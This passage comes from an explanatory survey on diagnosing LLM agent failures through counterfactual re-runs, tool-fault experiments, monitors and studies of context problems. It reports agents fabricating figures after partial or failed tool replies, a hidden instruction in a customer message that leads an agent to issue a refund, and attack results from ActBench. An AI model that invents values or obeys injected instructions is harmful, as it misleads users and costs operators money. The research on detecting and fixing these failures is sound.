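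The value 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle bracket measures how much individual outcomes vary, and the last is the difference the engineer wants to detect. So the engineer needs about 40 runs in each group, or 80 in all.

Detecting smaller effects takes far more runs. By the same formula, the 5-point gain from a new model when the tool is already correct takes about 1,250 runs in each group. The interaction term of −20 points takes about 170 in each of the four cells, because its estimate combines the chance variation of all four. With five runs in each group, a measured difference of 30 points would have a margin of error of nearly 60 points either way.

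Forty runs of a single booking show only what happens with that booking. A claim about bookings in general needs many different tasks, because repeating one task adds less information than running a new one. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) plan an experiment, not yet run, with 288 starting points and three runs from each, or 864 runs in every group. They expect each group to provide only as much information as 400 to 550 independent runs, which would let them detect differences of about 8 to 10 points.

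Canale and Soulis tested 13 diagnosing models on 62 failures, with five continuations of each failure, and the scores still had margins of about 10 points either way. The best model scored 51.3 points above the control and the worst 32.3, but no difference between two models was statistically significant after correction for the 78 comparisons.

### Replaying or correcting a single step

An engineer who suspects that a particular step caused a failure can rerun the agent from that step. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool that can let the same model decide again at that step, force a particular action, replace the result of a tool call, edit the history, or switch to another model from that step onwards. The tool then continues the run many times and reports how much the probability of a bad outcome changes, with a margin of error.

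In Shah's example, a customer service agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Repeating the decision can change the outcome, but repeating the refund step changes little. That step looks like the cause, though it only carries out a decision the agent has already made.

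Repeating the harmless lookup can also change the outcome, because the agent then makes the later decision again. An early step can therefore appear to matter only because it comes before the step that does. To avoid this mistake, Shah chooses the *latest* step at which deciding again still measurably changes the outcome. After that point, the agent is committed to the bad outcome.

If two steps cause a failure only when both go wrong, testing them one at a time counts the same failure twice or misses it. For these cases, Causal Agent Replay estimates Shapley values, which divide responsibility among the steps. Shah validated the tool on small artificial models of a run whose true causes he had chosen. In one model, two of the three steps were equally responsible, and their values should have added up to 0.91. The tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and roughly zero for the third.

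This shows that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but not how well the tool diagnoses real agents. Shah's demonstrations used simulated tools without real side effects. An engineer would also learn little about faults outside the model by making it decide again. In version (a), the agent would choose from the same ten flights each time and correctly pick the one at $240. The engineer would find the fault only by replacing the tool's result.

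In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) correct the steps of a failed run instead of repeating them. They have a language model propose three small corrections to each step, then work out what would follow. A step counts as responsible if at least one correction turns the failure into a success. They tested this on more than 3,000 problems in arithmetic, programming, web search and medical research, and report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%).

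Not every repair counted in that figure was tested by running the agent. For programming tasks, CausalFlow executed the corrected code. For the two sets of web tasks, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 of these predicted repairs by hand in each set and found that 90.9% were right in one and 86.2% in the other.

The model that proposed the corrections had been given the correct answer for reference and told not to use it directly. Without the answer, the result rose slightly on programming tasks but fell by 21 percentage points on SealQA Hard, a set of difficult web questions where the repair rate in the main experiment was only 21.9%. Many of the "corrections" on the web questions therefore probably depended on help that the agent could never have had, and a re-run with such help is weak evidence of what caused the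 original failure.

CausalFlow also lacks the control runs that Canale and Soulis use. If repeating a failed run unchanged had a 28% chance of success, at least one of three repeats would succeed 63% of the time. A rule that counts any success in three attempts could therefore identify a step as the cause even when correcting it had no effect.

A repair may not identify where a failure began, even in a well-controlled test. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy would repair the run, and so would correcting the refund amount. Because both corrections work, an engineer still has to use the origin criterion to decide that the fault lies at step 5.

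### Repeating the error on new tasks

A successful re-run explains one failure, which may have depended on details of that task. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an explanation carries over to other tasks. The system keeps the condition suspected of triggering the error and changes the subject, the data or the output format. For instance, if an agent analysed a spreadsheet but stopped before saving the required report, the system builds "sibling" tasks, such as querying a database and saving the result. The same agent attempts these tasks, and a language model judges whether the same error occurs.

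An explanation counts as a recurring behaviour of the agent if the error appears in at least two-thirds of the siblings, with a minimum of three siblings. Huang and colleagues began such tests for 119 explanations and completed three or more siblings for 94 of them:

| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Error recurred in no sibling | 48 |
| Error recurred in fewer than two-thirds of siblings | 26 |
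| Error recurred in at least two-thirds of siblings | 20 |

About half of the explanations therefore failed to predict any further errors, although each came from a real trace. Some may have applied only to the original task. An engineer who changes an agent's general instructions because of one failure may be fixing a problem that will not recur.

However, sibling tasks do not isolate the trigger, because every sibling contains it. An agent that always forgets to save files would repeat the error in every sibling, regardless of the proposed trigger. To show that the trigger matters, the engineer also needs tasks without it. Sibling tasks show how general an error is, so they work best combined with a counterfactual re-run, which shows what the error depends on.

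Huang and colleagues checked ProbeAgent's descriptions of shared errors by asking two people to judge 30 failures. On average, the two judges accepted 90.0% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83.3% of similar but incorrect ones. This is evidence that the descriptions fit the failures, but it does not test whether the stated causes are right.

Building the tasks was error-prone. In 1,451 rounds of construction, automatic checks rejected 349 candidates, usually because the reference solution failed or an agent could pass by doing nothing. A reviewing model rejected another 638 that had passed these checks. In 565 rounds, the reviewer found a shortcut that earned credit without the intended work. If a task is defective, an agent's success or failure on it is not evidence about the suspected cause.

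### The case for running the experiment

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that researchers who attribute an agent's failure to something in its history should test that claim by experimentally changing the history. A finished transcript shows only what accompanied the failure, not what caused it. Many researchers already define the decisive error as the one whose correction would have saved the run, but they ask a model to find it by reading the transcript. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want them to correct the suspected error and continue the run from there.

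A set of 24,000 recorded runs from ActBench, a collection of tests in which attackers try to make agents act unsafely, illustrates the risk. Of the attacks that succeeded in tasks that could be classified, 84.9% had reached the agent through the responses of online services. But 84.6% of the tasks delivered the attack that way, so the high share of successes does not show that such services are especially dangerous. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the data showed no clear difference between services and local files.

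The proposed experiments start from a saved state and give the agent one of four kinds of altered history:

- **Healed history:** the experimenter corrects earlier errors. A search on the wrong date becomes a search on the right one.
- **Provenance swap:** the words stay the same but come from a different source. The claim that $240 is the lowest fare appears as a tool's output instead of the agent's own statement.
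- **Placebo history:** harmless text of the same length replaces the original, to test whether length alone causes the failure.
- **Counterfactual injection:** the experimenter inserts an error, an outdated value or a compaction summary where there was none.

In all four, the outside world stays fixed, so the experiment measures only the effect of what the agent reads. This is a problem if the error has already changed the world. If the agent has paid for the wrong flight, a corrected history in which it bought the right one will contradict the airline's database. To measure the full effect, the engineer has to restart from before the purchase or change the database to match the corrected history.

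The main objection to this standard is that every claim would need a restorable environment and dozens of runs, and an agent that has sent real emails or moved real money cannot simply repeat those actions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp allow for a less demanding method, such as a trained judge, if researchers have first validated it against executed experiments. But when a company is about to replace a model or sue a supplier because of a diagnosis, 80 runs are a modest amount of work to check whether the diagnosis is right.

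### Checking that the restored run matches the original

A re-run is informative only if the restored state really matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment whose tools can fail at random. They saved the state at 24 points, restored each one five times and compared the copies with the live run. A fixed script chose the actions, so no language model was involved. The table gives the number of points, out of 24, at which the runs differed:

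| Comparison | 5% of tool calls fail | 20% of tool calls fail |
|---|---|---|
| Restored copies against each other | 0 | 0 |
| Restored copies against the live run | 9 | 20 |
| Copies against the live run, random stream also restored | 0 | 0 |
| Final grade against the live run | 0 | 0 |

The saved files were identical down to the last byte, but they were incomplete. A computer draws its "random" numbers from a fixed sequence, and the files did not record the live run's position in that sequence. The restored copies all resumed from the same wrong position, so they matched each other, but different tool calls failed than in the live run. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored the position, every copy matched the live run. An engineer who only compares the copies with each other would miss the problem.

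It is unclear how much this matters in practice. The final grades never changed, because the script repeated failed calls until they succeeded. A language model might give up after a failed call or choose another plan, but the test did not measure that. A comparison of success rates requires tool failures to occur at the same rate and vary independently between runs, but re-runs need not repeat the original failures. If 40 copies start from the same position in the random sequence, they may have mostly the same tool failures and provide less evidence than 40 independent runs.

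Other parts of a state can also be lost without warning. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that restoring the database files had no effect until they also cleared copies held in memory, and no error message appeared. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), also on AppWorld, separates the question of which failed runs can be reconstructed well enough to study from the question of whether a proposed repair works. To check their reconstructions, Canale and Soulis repeat every recorded action from the beginning, and they change something only if each result is identical to the recorded one.

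Exact repetition is harder when the model runs on a provider's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to one hosted service, and the replies differed in all four comparisons. On a system they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Shah explains that computation on shared servers can vary even at settings meant to remove randomness, so his tool reports how often repeated actions match. Engineers who use hosted models therefore usually have to compare success rates over many runs, and even this method fails when the users or other agents involved adapt to what the agent does.

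## Diagnosing and fixing failures that begin with tools and the environment

A tool's reply is often the easiest part of a run to change and test. When a trace points to a tool, it helps to ask what the agent could have known from the reply it got. Four situations need different checks and repairs:

| Situation | Example from flight booking | How to check | First repair to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
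| The tool refuses the request | The search returns "access denied" | Read the error in the trace | Grant access or provide another source |
| The tool returns plausible but incomplete data | The search lists 10 of the day's 34 flights | Repeat the query outside the agent and compare | Return everything or state the total |
| The tool works but hides the state the agent needs | A filter from an earlier search is still on | Compare the agent's assumptions with the real state | Report the state in every reply |
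| Earlier work has damaged the environment | A previous run left a duplicate reservation | Run the same task from a clean state | Check each piece of work before the next one builds on it |

### Refusals and incomplete data

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, compared the first two situations in a test environment called RetryRealistic. Its agents read real files, query real databases, call a local web server and run a limited set of shell commands. Each of its 30 tasks has a known answer and a second way to reach it if a tool call fails. The researchers made one chosen call in each task fail in one of nine ways. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases are temporary, and each retry has a 50% chance of success. The other six persist however often the agent retries.

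The four agents were built on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each attempted every task three times under each applicable fault, which gave 2,100 runs with a planned fault. A judge model compared the final answers with the known ones. It marked an answer as a *fabrication* if the answer stated a wrong or unsupported value, and as an *honest failure* if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

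| Fault | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Script exits with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
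| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

"Fabrication" is a misleading word for some of these answers. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because the tool had returned only half of the rows. The agent had added up those rows correctly. This is the same kind of failure as version (a) of the booking, in which the agent picks the cheapest of ten flights.

The 38.3% figure probably understates the danger of partial data. Of the 324 runs planned with this fault, 17 never made the targeted call, and in another 84 the fault changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row. If all the fabrications came from the remaining 223 runs, the rate among them was about 56%.

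Agents that were denied permission usually admitted failure but rarely found a way around the denial, partly because the test stopped them from changing file permissions. When the researchers allowed such changes, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers on the affected tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. An operator should allow these repairs only where the restriction is accidental, because an agent that can change permissions can also override an intentional restriction.

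### Why agents accept bad data

The nine faults differ in more than the content of the reply, so Kaynar and colleagues also ran a payload swap. They kept the tool, the point of failure and its persistence the same, and changed only what came back. Each kind of reply had 324 runs:

| Reply | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 35.2% | 22.8% | 42.0% |
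| Valid but empty result | 19.8% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| Explicit denial | 16.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

This is good evidence that the content itself causes many of the fabrications, but the effect varies by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a plain denial. The small Llama-3.1-8B fabricated almost as often with a denial (33%) as with partial data (37%).

Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism *silent ingestion*, in which the agent accepts bad data on first contact and builds its answer on it. In 554 (91%) of the 609 runs where a partial or malformed reply was due, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. But an agent that doesn't repeat a call may still doubt the data and check another source. Repeating the call would not have helped, because these faults persist.

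The researchers also report that agents fabricated in 20.7% of runs with at most one retry of a visibly failing call, but in only 7.0% of runs with three or more. Part of this difference comes from how they counted, because calls that return partial data never fail visibly, so runs with that fault tend to fall into the low-retry group. Among refusals alone, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% regardless of the number of retries. Telling agents to retry more often would therefore probably do little to reduce fabrication.

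A test that made agents act without first writing out their reasoning provides better support for silent ingestion. Their rate of correct answers did not change, but fabrication on partial data rose from 38% to 52%. Writing out the reasoning seems to give an agent a chance to notice that a result looks incomplete.

### Whether the fault matters more than the model

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the type of fault than on the model. They base this on the share of variation in outcomes that each factor accounts for. For fabrication, the type of fault accounts for 6.1% of the variation and the model for 3.8%. Both shares are small, and the remaining 90% or so comes from the task, particular combinations of model and fault, and chance.

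The comparison also depends on which faults and models the researchers chose. Going by the rates in the first results table, partial data alone accounts for more than three-quarters of the share attributed to faults. Rates for the other eight faults range from 6.1% to 16.4%, a narrower spread than the one between models, from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

The results therefore support the narrower claim that partial data is unusually dangerous, because it produced more fabrication than any other fault in all four agents. For the other faults, the choice of model seems to matter at least as much as the type of fault. The choice of model certainly affects recovery, since DeepSeek-V4 gave correct answers in 67.6% of runs and Llama-3.1-8B in 18.9%. A model that recovers well can still fabricate often. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly in 62.9% of runs and fabricated in 19.0%.

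### Checking the answer

Kaynar and colleagues' main fix is a monitor that supervises the agent. Once an error has appeared in the trace, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews each step and can send the agent advice. When the agent submits an answer, ordinary code checks whether the answer's main figures appear in any tool output, and recalculates simple sums, averages and counts from the retrieved rows. The stronger model then checks whether the answer addresses the original question. If a check fails, the agent gets one chance to revise the answer.

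An earlier version asked a model whether the answer was a fabrication. Of its 118 vetoes, 39 were of correct answers and 46 were of wrong ones, so it was hardly better than chance at telling them apart. The code checks avoid this problem by comparing the answer with the data.

| Version | Correct, all faults | Fabrication, all faults | Fabrication, partial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% |
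| Instruction to be honest about missing data | 44.9% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Monitor with code checks on the answer | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% |
| Monitor with code checks and a final check by a model | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% |

Some of the gain may come from a stronger model's advice during the run, rather than from checking answers. The two Llama agents had the most to gain from such advice, and they improved most. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less with the monitor, but its rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points.

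The monitor helped little with partial data. It acts only after an error, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs. The code checks also compare an answer only with what the tools returned, so if the tools return half the rows, a correct sum of those rows passes. To catch the mistake, the monitor would need separate information, such as the number of rows in the database. The tool is usually the best source for this.

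### Making the tool report its own failure

A second study suggests that clear error reports from tools can help prevent dishonest responses. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) made agents call a tool that never returned a usable value. They counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value that the tool's reply could not support or blamed a rule or limit that did not exist. With ordinary instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no dishonest responses when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but had blacked out the requested value, 45.3% of responses were dishonest.

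Only 3.5% were dishonest when the reply broke off before the requested value. The rate was high for partial data in RetryRealistic, where half a table of revenue still produces a believable total, whereas Sethi and colleagues' truncated replies contained nothing that could pass for the answer. The danger therefore seems to lie in replies that report success and contain something resembling an answer.

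Sethi and colleagues also found a simple fix, which was to have the model write a status line before each answer, with "FAILED" whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. Across all their failure types, dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. They also examined the standard instructions of nine agent frameworks and found that none covered what to do when a tool fails.

Every reply in their test was unusable, so the results do not show how often the status line would lead an agent to reject good data. The status line is also unlikely to help in version (a) of the booking, because a list of ten flights looks usable. Kaynar and colleagues' honesty instruction failed on partial data for much the same reason. In version (a), the search tool itself has to report that it is showing 10 of 34 flights.

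### Tools that hide the state an agent needs

Some tools work as designed and still leave the agent badly informed. Song and colleagues studied such cases in five areas: airline bookings, online shopping, file management, customer records and medical records. Of the 50 tasks per area, they used 30 to study failures and design fixes, and kept 20 for testing. They sorted 142 failed runs, with 3,656 turns in all, into six types by the first subtask that went wrong.

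For five of the types, they designed a change to the existing tools. The table adds up their counts for GPT-4.1 across the 150 design tasks:

| First failure in the run | Change to the tools | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does not find all the data | Show how many records remain | 13 | 2 |
| The agent loses track of its position | Confirm each change, such as the new folder and its contents | 3 | 1 |
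| The agent makes a mistake with a tool's output | Sort or calculate inside the tool | 14 | 6 |
| The agent breaks a rule of the business | Check the rule inside the tool and state what it allows | 4 | 4 |
| The agent does not follow the user's instruction | None | 7 | 11 |
| The agent runs out of turns or tokens | Run the likely next call at once and return both results | 12 | 8 |
| All failures | | 53 | 32 |

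Bundling calls saved tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, in the customer-record tasks. A search could return more than 200 cases, which the agent then had to write out again as input for the tool that calculated their average handling time. The changed search tool also calculates the average and returns it with the cases. This fixed three of the five tasks that had run out of tokens. In the other two, the list of cases alone was too long. Returning the average wastes tokens when the agent does not need it, so bundling suits calls that nearly always follow one another.

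Moving rule checks into the tools had no net effect on the count. A check inside a tool can block a forbidden change to a reservation, but it can't help when the agent refuses a valid request, because the agent never calls the tool. For those cases, Song and colleagues made the lookup tool return whether each reservation could be changed.

The changes raised success by an average of 11.8 percentage points on the design tasks and 7.0 points on the unseen tasks across GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3. The gain on unseen tasks is the fairer estimate. With 100 unseen tasks and three models, it amounts to about 21 more successes in 300 attempts. If the attempts before and after the change were independent, the margin of error would be about 8 points either way. Comparing results on the same tasks narrows that margin somewhat, but the gain is still not much larger than chance could produce.

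On xLAM-2 8B, a small model trained for tool use, the changes added 3.3 points on the design tasks and 8.8 on the unseen ones. Fixes should work at least as well on the tasks that inspired them, so chance probably affected both of these figures too.

### How one fix uncovered new failures

The medical tasks show why engineers should count all failures after a fix. GPT-4.1 originally failed 11 of the 30 design tasks, ten of them because it did not retrieve the complete patient record. Once the tool's output included the number of remaining records, all ten failures disappeared. But four runs now exceeded the token limit and one broke a rule, so five tasks still failed.

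Before the fix, the agents read part of the record, mistook it for the whole and stopped early with a wrong answer. These short runs used few tokens, so the limit of 20,000 tokens per task had no effect. With the fix, the agents kept going to collect the full record, and some reached the limit before finishing. The cost of the medical tasks also rose by 29% to 33%.

Song and colleagues had checked that every task could be solved within the limit, but an agent could still exceed it by retrieving more than it needed. The tight limit resembles a dormant fault. The researchers recorded only the first failure in each run, so a later problem was not counted until they had fixed the earlier one. The increase in failures to follow instructions, from 7 to 11, has a similar explanation. An engineer who measured only retrieval would report that the fix had worked every time, although the total number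 of failures was still nearly half the original. A sensible next step would be to let the tool filter records so that it can return complete answers that are also short.

### Results on newer models

The three main models in Song and colleagues' study are ones that OpenAI released in 2025. No one seems to have repeated the experiment directly, but two studies from late 2026 test the same idea with changes that a coding agent designs.

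At Netflix, Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *AT-AT*, had a coding agent read traces of failed and successful runs and then edit the tools. They ran each unseen task 30 times before and after, with GPT-4.1 as the customer service agent:

| Area | Before | After | Chance of so large a difference if the edits had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 52.2% | 59.2% | 23% |
| Retail | 77.0% | 74.7% | 23% |
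| Telecom | 29.5% | 36.8% | 0.3% |

Only the telecom gain is statistically significant. The airline gain of 7.0 points, the same size as Song and colleagues' average gain on unseen tasks, could still be due to chance even after hundreds of runs. In the telecom tests, success rose by less than two points when the coding agent could edit only the tool descriptions, so changing what the tools returned probably mattered most. When Ravichandran and colleagues averaged results over five models, no area showed a significant gain, so edits that help one agent may do little for others that share its tools.

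Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOpt*, gave their coding agent more freedom. It could reorganise the files and data as well as the tools, with the main aim of reducing cost. It worked with Claude Haiku 4.5, and the researchers then tried the changed environment with other models on office tasks from a benchmark called AutomationBench:

| Model | Success before | Success after | Change in cost |
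|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 16.7% | −73% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 20.7% | 32.8% | −69% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.2% | 24.7% | −89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.5% | 33.3% | −77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.8% | 35.2% | −68% |

The strongest model's success rate rose only 1.3 points, from 33.83% to 35.17%, and fell slightly on two other benchmarks. Its costs still fell by half or more on all three. For a strong model, a better environment may mainly save work it could have done anyway. The gains in success that Song and colleagues reported for 2025 models are therefore a poor guide to what the same fixes would achieve today, but their finding that better tools can also reduce cost has held up well.

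Li and colleagues also describe changes that made things worse. A new search tool found the right files along with many irrelevant ones, and the agent spent more by reading them all. In another case, the coding agent added a program that split database commands at every semicolon, even those inside quoted text. The fault damaged some commands from the first round of changes until the fifth. The agents that used the program could not see what it had done, so they attributed the errors to their own work and rebuilt it. A new tool needs tests with known answers before agents rely on it, because a faulty fix can be as hard to notice as the original fault.

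### Damage left by the agent's own earlier work

An agent that edits files, records or code changes what later runs will find. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 304 real software bugs in 100 chains, each a series of bugs in overlapping parts of one program. In one condition, the agent started each bug with the developers' fixes for all earlier bugs in the chain already applied. In the other, it started from the code left by its own earlier fixes.

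Averaged over seven models and three ways of managing context, success fell from 58.9% with the developers' fixes to 36.5% with the agent's own. The difference grew along the chain:

| Model and starting code | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, developers' earlier fixes | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.5, its own earlier fixes | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, developers' earlier fixes | 60.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
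| Claude Opus 4.7, its own earlier fixes | 60.0% | 38.0% | 24.0% |

When the earlier fixes are correct, success rises along the chain, so the later bugs are not inherently harder. Success is the same in both conditions at the first bug because no fixes come before it.

When the agents used the simplest way of managing context and worked on code containing their own earlier fixes, they failed on 663 bugs that came second or third in a sequence. In 318 of these cases (48%), the same model solved the bug when it started from the developers' code. Jin and colleagues call these failures *chain errors*. Among the chain errors they could trace to a single file, earlier fixes that did too little outnumbered those that did too much by about nine to one. In MONAI, a medical imaging library, the developers had changed five files to solve one issue. The agent changed only the two that the issue named,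 and a later test failed even though the agent's next fix was correct. In another project, an agent did too much by rewriting three unrelated files, and all eight tests for a later bug failed.

The count of 318 is less certain than the overall drop in success. Some of these failures may be due to chance rather than the inherited code. The developers' fix may also have included work that the issue never mentioned. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a small portion of failures may arise because a later test requires something nobody could have inferred from an earlier issue. In those cases, the agent's "incomplete" fix resembles the booking in version (c), where the user never mentioned the bag.

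A chain error can count as an interaction failure or an internal fault, depending on how much of the history the analyst includes. Within the run on the third bug, it is an interaction failure, because the same model succeeds when it starts from correct code. Over the whole chain, the error may originate in the model's own incomplete fix to the first bug. In that case, an engineer who looks only at the last run could spend days improving how the agent handles the third bug instead of correcting how it handles the first.

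Letting the agent keep its conversation from the earlier bugs barely helped. Average success was 36.9% with the conversation and 36.5% without it, although GPT-5.5 gained 4.6 points. Reviewing each fix before the next task starts is a more promising remedy, though the experiment did not test it. The review should include other files that depend on the change, because an incomplete fix can pass the tests for its own bug.

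## Diagnosing and fixing failures that begin in the context

A run can fail even when every tool returns the right data, because the model acts on its context and not on the tools' original replies. By the time it books a flight, the fare in its context may be out of date, or a summary may have dropped the user's request to avoid overnight stops. Five kinds of problem are common, and each has its own sign and its own test:

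| Problem | Example from flight booking | Sign in the trace | Re-run that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The bag fee never entered the context | The model uses a value that appears nowhere earlier | Add the fact and nothing else |
| Distraction | Results for another route surround the right list | The model uses a real value from the wrong record | Replace the irrelevant text with neutral text of the same length |
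| Stale state | The fare rose from $180 to $210 after the search | The value was correct when the model read it but not when it acted | Update the value where it stands |
| Dropped constraint | A summary omits "no overnight stops" | Behaviour changes just after a compaction | Continue from the same point with the summary and with the original history |
| Carried-forward error | The model wrote early on that bags are free, and still relies on it | A wrong statement recurs in the model's own messages | Correct the statement and continue |

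The best starting point is the exact text the model received at the step where it went wrong. If the needed fact is absent, the model's earlier inputs show whether the fact never arrived or a summary removed it. If the fact is present, only a re-run can tell the remaining explanations apart.

The test for distraction uses the placebo history that Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose as its neutral text. If the agent succeeds with this text, the content of the original text caused the failure. If the agent succeeds only when the context is shorter, the length of the context caused it.

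Staleness is the hardest problem to see in a trace, because an old fare looks like a current one. To detect it, the engineer needs the airline's record of the fare at the time of booking.

### Distraction by irrelevant data

For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 traces by hand, 30 from each of three models on each of ten office tasks. One task asked for the revenue from one product category in one region. The agent needed three of the database's six tables. DeepSeek V3.1 got the answer right in 20 of 30 runs. In all ten failures, it multiplied the order amount by a base price from an unneeded table, although the order amount was already the revenue. Granite 4 Small, a much smaller model, made the same mistake in some of its 11 failures. In four others, it gave up after concluding that a table was missing, although it had just retrieved the list of tables.

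Roig blames the irrelevant tables, but he did not rerun the task without them, and his other results make the explanation less certain. DeepSeek V3.1 succeeded in all 30 runs of a task where only one of four spreadsheets mattered. Granite succeeded more often on a question with six tables (19 of 30 runs) than on a different question with four (13 of 30).

Another possible explanation is the column's name, ORDER_AMT. A model that took "amount" to mean the number of units would be right to multiply it by a price. The problem would then be that the context lacks a description of what the column contains. Renaming the column while leaving the price table in place would show which explanation is correct, whereas removing the table would prevent the wrong calculation under either one.

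Reading less data can also cause failures. On a task with four spreadsheets, DeepSeek V3.1 failed 10 of 30 runs, and in every failure it had looked at only the first few lines of each file. It then guessed values it had not seen, such as the value that marked an order as inactive.

### Errors the model has already made

Long runs fail more often than short ones even when nothing is wrong with the context. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and cannot recover from a mistake, its chance of completing *t* steps is *p*ᵗ. At 99% per step, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps and a 37% chance of completing 100. A higher failure rate on long runs therefore suggests a context problem only if per-step accuracy falls as the run goes on.

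*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that models' accuracy falls over successive turns, and tested why. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. Each turn supplied one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

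When the history is fully correct, any loss of accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 comes from length. Larger models lost less accuracy, and the largest (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100. But even these models became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its own earlier mistakes are in the context.

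Letting the models reason before answering stopped earlier mistakes from lowering their accuracy. With this "thinking" mode on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. This may be because they were trained with rewards for success, or because the reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in their context, but the experiment did not separate the two. The models did not refer back to their earlier answers in their reasoning. That works for a sum, but an agent that has to build on its own code must refer back to it.

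Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks to see whether the effect matters in practice. They estimate that 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resemble self-conditioning. These estimates are based on labels of finished traces, and the labels include overlong plans and misjudged progress, which can have other causes.

### The same wrong claim from a different source

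Models also treat a wrong claim differently depending on where it appears to come from. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, inserted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning. They kept only the tasks on which the model then failed to correct it, and asked the model to audit its work. In the other conditions, they added an identical copy of the claim as a user message, as a tool's reply or in a block labelled "memory". The table shows how often four of the models explicitly rejected the claim on arithmetic tasks, with 30 tasks per model:

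| Model | Own reasoning only | Copy in user message | Copy in tool reply | Copy in memory block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 60.0% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |

In 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, at least one outside source raised the rate significantly, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised it by only 6.7 points, so repetition does not explain the effect. Part of the increase comes from setting the claim apart. For Qwen2.5-72B, plain tags around the claim raised the rate from 16.7% to 40.0%, and the memory label raised it to 70.0%.

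The models' final answers hardly changed, because the models often recalculated correctly without mentioning the mistake. The experiment therefore shows when a model will report an error, but gives little evidence about whether it will complete the task. An unreported error can still do harm if it stays in the context and a later step relies on it.

The effect may also be weaker in newer models. In a small check, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, rejected the claim every time in every condition. Instructions can also weaken the protection that the outside label gives. When Chen and colleagues told Qwen2.5-72B to treat the memory block as true without checking, the share of answers that adopted the false claim rose from 3.3% to 70%. An operator who presents stored notes to an agent as established fact takes the same risk.

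### What summaries lose

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, studied compaction in AppWorld, where an agent can look up almost anything again. They restored the state of the apps at 590 compactions and ran 4,640 continuations of up to five actions each. Some continuations used the new summary, and others used the less compressed history, which was any previous summary plus the recent messages in full. They did not check whether the restored states matched the originals.

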